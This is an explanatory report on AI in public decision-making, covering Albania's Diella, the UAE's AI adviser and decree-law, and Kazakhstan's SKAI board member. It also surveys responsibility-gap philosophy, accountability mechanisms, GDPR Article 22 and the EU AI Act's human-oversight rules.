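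Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the relevant parts of both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or in law, and that this bypassed the constitutional safeguards for appointing a minister.

The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. It considered three possible grounds for reviewing the decrees and found that none applied, according to its announcement, which appears in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

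- The court can review general rules, but these provisions affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures.
- It can settle conflicts between branches of the state, but the members of parliament were not a party to one.
- It can examine whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but here there was no office-holder, whatever the decrees called Diella.

The court therefore let the word "minister" stand because it had no legal effect. In the full judgment, published on 9 November, the court called Diella a program without legal capacity and an instrument for processing data in procurement, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Diella has no ministry either, since it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented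 and would have struck out the provisions as unconstitutional.

The court also stated a general principle that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible for exercising them. If Diella chose the winner of a tender and no official adopted the choice, a losing bidder could argue that nobody with the power to award the contract had done so. But the court did not examine any tender, and its announcement doesn't specify how closely an official must look at a recommendation before adopting it, so an official who signed everything Diella recommended might formally comply with the principle.

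The government can point out that no power has passed to a machine. The opposition can reply that Rama announced the opposite, and that no law ever defined what he announced.

### The agency that built Diella

Prosecutors are investigating corruption at the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which developed and hosts Diella. According to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, an Albanian summary of reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, the investigation covers rigged tenders, cooperation with a criminal group and bribes. In September 2026 these were still suspicions, and they concerned the agency's managers rather than anything Diella had produced.

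Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes much further and calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The investigation alone does not establish that, but it weakens the integrity argument, because the people who give the program its instructions can still take bribes. Suppose two construction firms score 84 and 83 out of 100. An administrator who quietly changes the weight on "past experience" can reverse the order without approaching any evaluator, and the new weights will apply to every later tender.

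AKSHI also had a part in making the rules. It ran the public consultation on Albania's draft AI law in May and June 2026 and held both meetings at its own offices (AKSHI, 2026). It probably has more technical expertise than any other Albanian agency, but the law would presumably apply to its own best-known product.

Even an honest agency would face other risks. *Government by AI* (2025), from the anti-corruption research centre U4, gives the example of a version of Diella that guides companies through their applications. A bidder could ask it what losing bidders did right and use the answers to tailor its next bid to the system's criteria. If Diella could also read court records or lists of suspect companies, a competitor might extract confidential information from it. The government could cut off that access, but Diella would then be worse at spotting suspect companies. A model trained only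 on proven corruption might also miss the kinds that prosecutors never catch.

U4 sees a possible benefit in automation bias. If the software applies consistent, published rules, officials who follow it have less room to favour a friend. But the same deference to the software would lead them to dismiss a strange result as a coincidence, and the machine's apparent objectivity could then conceal corruption.

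### What Diella does in procurement

On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new procurement model, in which a central purchasing body buys on behalf of ministries. Technology will support every stage, but people will still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. This is a clear retreat from the promise that Diella would award all tenders. The public broadcaster's report that day, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026), still called Diella a minister. The broadcaster also announced that a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", would soon join it.

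In the same presentation, Rama said Diella would supervise technical specifications, price limits, and the examination and evaluation of bids. It would also keep a virtual file on every business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, so that companies would no longer have to collect certificates from different offices.

These stages can settle a tender before any official chooses a winner. If a hospital's specification for a scanner demands a feature that only one manufacturer offers, an honest committee will pick that manufacturer's bid. A price limit of €1 million excludes a better machine at €1.05 million. If Diella writes the specification, it has much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, even though people sign the contract.

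"Supervision" could also mean a more modest and more useful role, in which officials write the specification and Diella warns them if only one company can meet it. This would resemble Gooen's proposal that AI should watch the people in charge. Rama's speech supports both readings, because he also mentioned using AI to draft the documents.

Most of this is still a plan. Fourteen months after presenting Diella as the minister who would award the contracts, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. The court's description of a data-processing instrument suggests some current use in tenders, but Rama described Diella's role in them almost entirely in the future tense.

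Rama defended Albania's record by pointing out that contracts negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. He said that only 23% of contracts attracted a single bid in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the EU. These are good results if they are accurate, but Diella can hardly have caused them, since the government has yet to build the system that is supposed to use it. The figures also measure competition rather than honesty, because a tender still has three bids if three companies secretly agree who will win.

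### Thirty-two AI assistants for UAE ministers

The UAE presented its software as an adviser, not a minister. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 the cabinet approved a "Cabinet AI Adviser" made up of 32 specialised assistants. The assistants analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects, compare them with practice abroad and make recommendations. They also follow up on decisions with ministers around the clock. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the goal was "faster and more accurate decisions".

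The 32 assistants divide up the work and advise ministers, who make the decisions. Following up on decisions could be as influential as advising on them. If a system recommends a policy and later reports on how well ministers carried it out, its errors may go unnoticed unless someone else checks the results.

The UAE plans a larger change below cabinet level. It aims to convert half of its government operations, services and tasks to AI agents within two years, under the principle "human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026), which carries a report from the state news agency. In late November the cabinet approved FedAI, a shared national platform for building and running AI assistants, and reviewed plans for Mira, a personal assistant that all users of government services are due to get from March 2027.

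A shared platform is easier to secure and audit than dozens of separate ones, but one faulty update could affect every agency that depends on it.

### The UAE's rules for AI in government decisions

In December 2026 the UAE cabinet issued a federal decree-law on how government entities may use AI. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) sets out the law's main rules. The table applies them to Joan Pritchard's claim, as if her benefits agency were a UAE federal entity.

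| Rule | Consequence for Pritchard's claim |
|---|---|
| Entities may use AI in making decisions without amending each separate law | The agency could use its scoring system without new benefits legislation |
| AI may not exercise discretion, but may analyse and recommend | A person would have to decide anything the law leaves open |
| Using AI does not transfer or delegate an entity's powers | The agency would remain responsible for the refusal |
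| Human oversight must match the risks and the system's autonomy | Refusals would probably need closer oversight than changes of address |
| Entities must tell people if AI played a substantive part in preparing a decision with legal consequences | Her letter would have to mention the system |
| Existing rights to object, challenge and request a review remain | She could appeal if the law already allowed it |

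The ban on discretion may not keep people in charge of the difficult decisions. An eight-point threshold leaves no discretion in the usual legal sense, so if the decree-law uses the word that way, software could work out Pritchard's points and refuse her claim without breaking the ban. The mistake about the hospital letter would be an error of fact. The ban would protect her only if officials and courts treated weighing medical evidence as discretion too.

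Where the law does leave a choice open, AI may still recommend the answer, and an official as rushed as the one with 200 letters could sign it without reviewing it.

The rule against delegation is instead meant to stop an entity from avoiding responsibility by arguing that the software made the decision. Albania's court reached much the same position by interpreting the country's constitution. The UAE pairs the rule with a broad permission to use AI, while in Albania it limits how an existing announcement can be interpreted.

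Proportionate oversight is the most flexible of these rules, and its strength will depend on regulations the cabinet has yet to write. Entities have too many transactions to inspect them all. Federal entities completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year. If AI agents handled half of them and a person spent five minutes checking each, the checks would take about 12.8 million hours, a year's work for roughly 8,000 people. Checking 1% would take about 80 people. Many of these transactions involve no real decision, so a small sample may be enough for most of them, though it would rarely catch an isolated error like Pritchard's.

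The government presents the decree-law as a way to gain speed without reducing anyone's rights. Green would probably object to the general permission, because he wants public approval for each algorithm, whereas the UAE has removed the need to go back to the separate law behind each function. Entities must still assess and classify the risks, but the same cabinet sets the target for adopting AI and writes the rules that could slow adoption. Engin and colleagues would add that oversight from a distance is not enough for decisions about fundamental rights, however low an entity rates the risk.

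### A vote on a Kazakh board

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI would join its board of directors as a voting member. This appears to go further than anything in Albania or the UAE, because a vote gives the system a share in the decision.

However, Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors. Unless the fund has an exemption, SKAI's vote cannot count towards a binding majority and is in effect a published recommendation. How the fund treats the vote in practice is uncertain.

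Even a binding vote would rarely change the result by itself. On a board with eight human directors, SKAI's vote would matter only if the others split four to four. If each of them voted at random, that would happen 27% of the time, and it would happen far less often on real boards, where directors usually agree. SKAI could have more influence through any analysis the directors read before they vote. A director who wanted to reject a deal might also find it easier if SKAI voted against it too, or harder if she had to explain why she disagreed with SKAI.

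### Whether influence stayed with people too

Legal authority has stayed with people in both Albania and the UAE, and probably in Kazakhstan. In Albania, the important change so far may be which people hold it. Rama promised to take tenders away from ministries and give them to a machine. The machine has no legal powers, so the decrees left responsibility with the prime minister, and the new procurement model gives much of the purchasing to a central body. Someone who wanted to corrupt procurement would have fewer officials to bribe, but each would control more contracts.

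It is harder to tell how much influence the software has. As with the Polish clerks, a high rate of agreement would not be enough to show this. The Albanian government could find out by withholding Diella's ranking from a random half of the evaluation committees until they had ranked the bids themselves. If these committees chose Diella's top-ranked bid 70% of the time, and those that saw the ranking first chose it 95% of the time, the ranking would be changing the winner in about a quarter of tenders. With 200 tenders in each group, the true figure would probably lie between 18% and 32%.

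A cabinet makes too few comparable decisions for such an experiment. UAE ministers could instead write down their preferred option before reading the adviser's recommendation, and an official could count how often they changed their minds. This would not detect options that the assistants had left out and no minister had thought of. To find those, somebody outside the system would have to prepare a second set of options for at least some decisions.

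## Who answers for a wrong decision

According to Albania's constitutional court and the UAE's decree-law, using AI does not change who is responsible. From that principle, Joan Pritchard can tell which body is responsible for her refusal, but not whether anyone there could have prevented the mistake or can now explain it. Philosophers have argued for two decades over whether automation produces harmful decisions that nobody can fairly answer for. Other writers fear instead that the blame will fall on whoever was working most closely with the machine.

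### Machines that nobody fully controls

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts and be free to choose among alternatives. The principle works well for ordinary machines. If someone burns down his house with a candle that works normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

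Machines that learn while they operate can create what Matthias calls a *responsibility gap*, where nobody had enough control over what the machine did to be justly held responsible for it. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error, and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The building's staff gave no wrong command. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Some errors were also unavoidable, because the lift learned by trial and error. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the harm they do.

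He also anticipated the suggestion that a person should check the machine's results. He writes that the machine often knows more than the checker or acts too fast, and that nobody would need the machines if an expert were available to supervise each one. That overstates the problem, since checking a draft can take less time than writing one. But little time is left for checking once an agency has used most of the time saved for other things, as with the officer who has two minutes for each letter.

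Pritchard's case is a weaker example of a gap than the lift case. Her agency can freeze its system so it does not learn in use, and anyone who has worked with a scanner knows that pages sometimes go in upside down. A frozen language model can still behave unpredictably, but an afternoon of testing would probably have revealed this fault.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks whether the programmers, the commander or the machine would be to blame if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who had surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and an autonomous system can by definition make choices they did not predict. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as he would by firing long-range artillery, but the more the weapon selects its own targets, the less fair it is to blame him for its choices. Punishing the machine would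 be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices without being fully responsible for them. He concludes that using them is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

Sparrow thinks a version of the problem remains even when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft because a computer has labelled it hostile is relying on a decision the computer made. Pritchard's officer relies on the four points on her screen in the same way.

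Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates compensation from punishment. The law can make a company pay for harm without proof that it did anything wrong, so people harmed by a robot can still be compensated. But psychological research suggests that people who suffer harm also want a culpable person to punish, and a person deserves such punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. If everyone who built and ran the machine took care, people will look for a culprit and find none. Danaher worries, among other things, that they will then punish someone who does not deserve it, but he does not use the lack of a culprit as an objection to robots.

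There is some evidence that people do not judge harm less wrong when a machine causes it. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story based on Sparrow's. Participants judged the bombing in the story about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI.

### Whether there is a gap at all

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a responsible human, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, then the demand to blame someone was mistaken, so there is still no gap. This argument works better for blame than for explanation, because Pritchard can reasonably ask why she was refused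 even if nobody did anything wrong.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is open to the idea that responsibility gaps exist but asks when they occur. He describes an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. When the vehicle injures bystanders, the engineer is plainly to blame, however unpredictable the vehicle was. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone involved took proper care and the machine's autonomy is what excuses them. Königs argues that those who believe in responsibility gaps have not described such a case.

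At Pritchard's agency, his test leads to a fairly ordinary inquiry. If nobody ran a few rotated pages through the system before using it, somebody was careless and there is no gap in responsibility. If the agency tested 5,000 scans of every kind, and the error came from a rare combination of rotation, faint ink and one model update, then perhaps nobody is to blame. But offices that used only paper also lost letters through nobody's fault, and few people considered this a serious moral problem.

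Königs adds that even if responsibility gaps exist, we need not worry much about them. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this makes no sense, because calling something a responsibility gap already treats it as a problem. They disagree largely over what the term means. Königs's definition does not assume that anyone ought to be held responsible, and he says that if it did, he would deny that gaps exist.

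Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that nobody is to blame for some harms, and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real problem is control, since people should build machines whose level of risk is morally acceptable. *Find the Gap* points out that people constantly act with incomplete knowledge and control, and still hold one another responsible.

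These replies seem to answer Matthias's original claim about blame well, but they mostly don't address another problem. Kneer and Christen summarise four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish. In a *culpability* gap, nobody can justly be blamed or held legally liable. In a *moral accountability* gap, people cannot understand or explain what a complex system did. In a *public accountability* gap, citizens cannot get an explanation for a public agency's decision. An *active responsibility* gap exists beforehand, when the people who design and use a system are not aware of their duties or not motivated to fulfil them.

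Matthias, Sparrow and most of their critics argue about culpability, but Pritchard's immediate problem is public accountability. That problem can arise without a learning machine, as it did in Robodebt, which used simple division.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Blaming that person protects the technology, or the company behind it.

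*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the first recorded pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. In March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. She had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the collision, but its designers had not programmed it to recognise a jaywalker, so it spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, roughly a human's reaction time.

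The law held the driver criminally liable, and Chiodo and colleagues criticise it for not holding the company accountable. The driver bears some of the blame, because she had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone. But her inattention does not excuse Uber for giving her a job that people are known to do badly, or for putting her in a car that could not recognise a common hazard.

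Office workers can also be held responsible for automated decisions they have little power over. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, gives the example of social media moderators. Before a moderator sees anything, software flags suspicious posts and removes some of them automatically. The moderator then ticks boxes under strict instructions and time pressure. Clyde objects to giving these reviewers responsibility without power, and wants the executives and engineers who design the process to answer for it.

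*Humanwashing* criticises what organisations say about these people before anything goes wrong. The term, modelled on greenwashing, means using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look safer than anyone has shown it to be. In robotics, the loop consists of sensors that send information to a controller, which sends commands back to the motors, and a person can sit at the controls. A benefits system has no such loop. It takes in papers from clinics and claimants and sends out a letter. In everyday English, someone "in the loop" is merely kept informed, so an agency can use the phrase to suggest that its officer has control when the officer has only a screen.

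The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. *Humanwashing* argues that this gave companies a reason to claim a human role without describing it. The essay is a polemic and does not count how often such claims mislead, but it suggests asking who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention changes anything. Pritchard's officer would do badly on the question of what they can see, and probably on whether their intervention changes anything.

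### Tracking and tracing

If the person at the end of the process can lack real influence or be blamed for errors they couldn't prevent, human control needs a different standard. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in 2018 with two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Under the *tracing* condition, an outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

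Pritchard's refusal fails the tracking condition because the agency scores claims to find out who is disabled, and the score did not reflect a letter that bore directly on this. Whether the refusal meets the tracing condition depends on people outside the case, such as a manager who knew the system misread some pages and accepted responsibility for using it anyway.

Neither condition requires a person to make the final decision. An AI council that reacted to the right evidence, run by a manager who understood its limits, could meet both, while an officer who approves letters she does not understand may contribute to neither. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar but stricter requirement for software, that at least one agent must have both decisive control and an informed understanding. In the sign-off design, control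 and understanding can easily belong to different people, since the officer can stop the letter but only the vendor's engineer understands the model.

### Explaining the decision or attributing it

Chiodo and colleagues use the *oracle machine*, a concept from computability theory, to classify the ways a person can take part in a decision. An oracle machine is a program that can pause to ask an outside source a question, and in this case the source is a person. They call a question *real* if the answer can change which results are still possible. Their classification has three kinds of design.

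- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real questions, and the person can only let the program continue or stop it.
- In *endpoint action* the program asks one real question at the end, and the person's answer is the result.
- In *involved interaction* the program asks real questions repeatedly and continues its work after each answer.

The veto design is trivial monitoring if the supervisor can only stop a refusal, and the sign-off design is too if the officer can only approve a letter or send it back. The advisory design is an endpoint action because the caseworker writes the decision after the system has finished.

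None of Pritchard's four designs is an involved interaction. In such a design, the system might ask a caseworker whether the clinic note describes a typical week, then whether a relapse every month should count as "most days", and adjust the score after each answer. Chiodo and colleagues prefer such designs because each question reveals something about what the program is doing. But after a dozen exchanges, it may be impossible to tell whether the caseworker or the system caused a wrong refusal, even with a record of every answer. In the sign-off design, it is easy to tell who approved the refusal but hard to tell why the score was four. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it.

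The trade-off is plausible, but "unavoidable" is stronger than the paper's mathematics supports. The formal definitions classify the designs but don't measure responsibility or explanation, and the trade-off rests on a verbal argument. An agency could weaken the trade-off by saving each session and replaying it with one answer changed. If changing the third answer raises the score from four to nine, that answer affected the score. Replay is limited, though, because twelve yes-or-no answers have 4,096 possible combinations, and a changed answer may lead the system to ask something the caseworker never considered.

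An easy answer about who is responsible can also be misleading. In the sign-off design, the officer's click is the most visible human act, so she is likely to take the blame for what the system and her manager did.

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) prove a more general limit, within a mathematical model, on how responsibility can be divided among individuals. They set four conditions: nobody is responsible for something they did not help cause, nobody's share exceeds what they could foresee, at least one agent has a non-trivial share, and the shares together cover the whole outcome. No scheme can meet all four once the AI agents are autonomous enough and humans and AI agents influence one another in a loop. More oversight or auditing does not help unless it reduces the AI agents' autonomy.

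A simplified example shows the conflict. Suppose that limited foresight caps a caseworker's responsibility for a harm at 30%, an engineer's at 25% and a manager's at 15%. Together they are responsible for at most 70% of the harm, leaving at least 30% that nobody is responsible for.

How much this matters depends on whether all the conditions are needed, and people already live without the last one. Matthias notes that when a Mars rover falls into a hole in a sandstorm through no one's fault, society blames nobody and shares the cost. The law also drops the second condition when it makes people pay for harm they could not foresee, as it sometimes does. The theorem may not apply to Pritchard's council, which reads a file and sends a letter without any human in the loop. The theorem is best read as a warning against looking for one culprit whose guilt matches the whole harm.

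### Pritchard's refusal under the four designs

Suppose Pritchard challenges her refusal before a tribunal that can summon officials. The table applies Bovens's three conditions for accountability to each design.

| Design | Who can explain the refusal | Whom the tribunal can usefully question | Whom the agency could fairly punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The caseworker, from the file | The caseworker | The caseworker, if he had time to read the file and did not |
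| Sign-off | Nobody, beyond what the screen showed | The officer about her screen, the manager about her quota | Possibly the manager, but hardly the officer |
| Veto | Nobody, since the supervisor never opened the claim | The supervisor, about the dashboard | Nobody, unless someone set up or tested the system carelessly |
| Council | Nobody who considered the claim | The officials who approved the council | Nobody, unless someone set up or tested the council carelessly |

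The answer is "nobody" in three of the four designs, including one where a human approved the letter. Even in the advisory design, the caseworker can explain his own decision but perhaps not the score that influenced it.

The clerk who scanned the page upside down contributed to the refusal in all four designs. But people who scan thousands of pages will sometimes scan one upside down, and an agency that lets one such mistake deprive someone of a benefit has designed its process badly, however convenient it would be to blame the clerk.

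The design makes little difference to who pays. If Pritchard wins her appeal, the agency owes her the missing benefit whether or not anyone was at fault. But if she has lost her home in the meantime, she may have to prove negligence to be compensated for that, depending on the country. She bears the loss of her home if she can't prove negligence, and both losses if she never appeals.

If the council itself had to answer for a decision, its models could write a fluent reply to the tribunal's questions, but the reply might not describe how the vote came about. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) reviews proposals to treat AI systems as quasi-responsible or give them legal personhood, along with the objection that punishing something incapable of suffering or guilt is meaningless. The philosopher Christian List has suggested treating some AI systems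 like group agents, according to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. A company is a familiar group agent, but it has money to pay a judgment and directors whom a court can question. An AI council has neither unless somebody supplies them. The agency can remove a bad model, but that would repair the council rather than hold it accountable.

### A named official

Several mechanisms could fill the empty places in the table. None requires a human to make every decision, and only one, an appeal to a person, gives a human the final say.

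The simplest approach is to name an official who answers for the system. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for what autonomous machines do. Kiener (2022) asks more generally whether people can close responsibility gaps at will.

By taking the post, an official can probably accept some kinds of responsibility, such as a duty to explain errors, apologise for them and resign if they are bad enough. It is harder to see how signing a form could make anyone guilty of an unforeseeable error, so the arrangement does little for people who want the punishment to be deserved. The official also needs the power to suspend the system, a budget for repairing it and regular figures on its errors. Without these, she is a moral crumple zone, blamed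 for failures she had little power to prevent. The role also means less if the person named faces no penalty. In Utah's pilot, a doctor's name appears on every renewal, but the state has agreed not to discipline the doctor for it.

### Logs and audits

A log is useful only if it records what somebody will later need to know. For Pritchard's claim, that means the page images exactly as the system received them and the model's version, instructions and output. In the sign-off design, the log should also show which documents the officer opened and for how long. This would protect an officer who reviewed the claim carefully, and would reveal whether a quota had made careful review impossible.

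With such a log, an investigator can turn the hospital letter the right way up and run the claim again. Because a language model's answers vary, she might run each version 50 times. If the system refuses the claim 48 times with the letter upside down and twice with it upright, she has found the cause without examining the model's internal workings. This works only if the agency can still run the same version of the model, which its contract with the vendor would have to guarantee.

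Someone has to examine the logs, so an agency also needs independent auditors who can search the system's records and question the people who bought it. Their findings have consequences only if they can publish them or trigger a suspension. Logs and audits work with any of the four designs, but they matter most for the council, where there is no official to question about an individual claim.

### Liability and insurance

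Under *strict liability*, the agency pays for harm its system causes, and the claimant does not have to prove fault. Danaher thinks strict liability and vicarious liability, which makes one party answer for another's acts, could together fill the compensation gap. Strict liability would help Pritchard equally under all four designs, unless the law exempted systems with a human in them, which would give the agency a reason to add a token officer.

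Strict liability also gives the agency a reason to improve its system, but only if claimants find out about the errors. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 200 people a week, and each loses £1,500 on top of the benefit, for example through debt or a forced move, for a total of £300,000. If the agency had to pay all of it, it could spend £100,000 a week to halve the errors and still save £50,000. But if only 7% of claimants came forward, roughly the share who challenged their fraud findings in Michigan, the agency would pay out £21,000 a week. Spending the same £100,000 to halve the errors would then reduce its payouts by only £10,500. Strict liability therefore needs a duty to search for other victims and pay them without waiting for a claim.

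The vendor may share the fault with the agency. Tibebu and Shemtaga point to *joint and several liability*, which lets a court hold several defendants liable together for an indivisible harm. The victim can then collect the full amount from any of them, and the defendants settle their shares among themselves. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma in the Compensation Act that same year. Full liability is safer for someone like Pritchard, because under a proportional rule she would not recover the full amount if the vendor went bankrupt.

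Matthias notes that societies already use insurance and taxation to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. An insurer might also refuse to cover a system that had not passed a test with rotated pages. But insurance turns an agency's wrongful refusals into a predictable expense, and if the agency can afford the premium, it may stop asking why they happen. As with strict liability, people receive compensation but no explanation, and no human decision-maker is needed.

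### An appeal to someone who has not seen the score

An appeal needs a human with the power to decide, but only for the claims that people dispute. If an agency refuses 5,000 claims a week and 5% of those claimants appeal, it has 250 appeals to hear. At an hour and a half each, they take 375 hours, the work of about 11 full-time staff. The agency could offer human appeals even if an AI council made every first decision.

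The person who hears the appeal should receive the original documents and be able to phone the claimant. To guard against confirmation bias, she should not see the score, the summary or the draft letter until she has recorded her own decision. She could still infer that the system had refused the claim, because only refused claimants appeal. To prevent this, the agency could mix in some claims that the system had awarded, which would also show how often she refuses people whom the system was right to pay.

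If the appeal officer still refuses Pritchard the benefit, she has now read the hospital letter and can be asked why it did not count. If she awards it, Pritchard has her money but still no explanation of the first decision, which the officer had no part in. To get one, Pritchard would need the log and an official whose job is to account for that decision.

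## What the law counts as a human decision

Joan Pritchard's legal right to an explanation, or to have a person review her claim, can depend on whether a human or a machine refused it. Legislators and judges have no common test for this. Some of their rules treat the officer who approves 200 letters a day as the decision-maker, while others count the refusal as automated even though the officer clicked to approve it.

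### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The organisation must then offer safeguards, which normally include the person's right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision.

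The rule is stricter for health data. Pritchard's agency could fully automate disability decisions only with the claimant's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Article 22 remains in force in the EU, although the UK has replaced it.

The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled out one version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept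 the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score played the determining role. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation of its method, and the bank generally lacked the information to give her one. Companies could then have avoided Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another send the refusal.

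Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the least clear condition was whether a score is a decision, and that the court settled this by relying on the German court's account of how lenders behave. Whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends on how people use it. If banks departed from the score half the time, it would presumably not count, but the judgment gives no figure for the threshold.

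If Pritchard's officer approves 199 of every 200 refusals, the four points on her screen look much like OQ's credit score. But the agency both calculates the score and sends the letter, so the court's worry about splitting the work between companies mostly doesn't apply. A high approval rate alone is also weak evidence that the score determines the outcome, as it was for Poland's clerks.

In guidance from 2018, the EU's data protection regulators warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. They said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, when drivers challenged Uber for deactivating their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that staff in Kraków had reviewed the findings, but the court was not persuaded that their part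 was much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated.

A person who shows that Article 22 applies gains a right to an explanation. In 2025 the CJEU held that a customer who had failed an automated credit check for a €10-a-month phone contract was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used. It suggested that a company might show how different data would have changed the result. If such an account showed Pritchard that the score relied on the clinic note and not on any hospital letter, she would see the mistake at once.

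### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

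- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this requires a person to approve each decision. A veto design could comply if the supervisor understood the system and could stop a refusal, and even an AI council could comply if officials monitored it and could halt it. The Act comes closest to requiring a human final say for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other decisions,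 Article 22 of the GDPR governs whether an EU agency may make them without human involvement.

The Act also focuses on what overseers are able to do. An agency could train Pritchard's officer on automation bias, give her a button to return drafts and write her authority into her job description. She would then have most of the listed abilities on paper, but with two minutes per letter she would rarely use them. With that quota, the agency would have trouble showing that it had given her the "necessary support".

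This duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the change to 27 July. Under *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, the duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside regulated products, it starts on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European trade body for the leasing industry.

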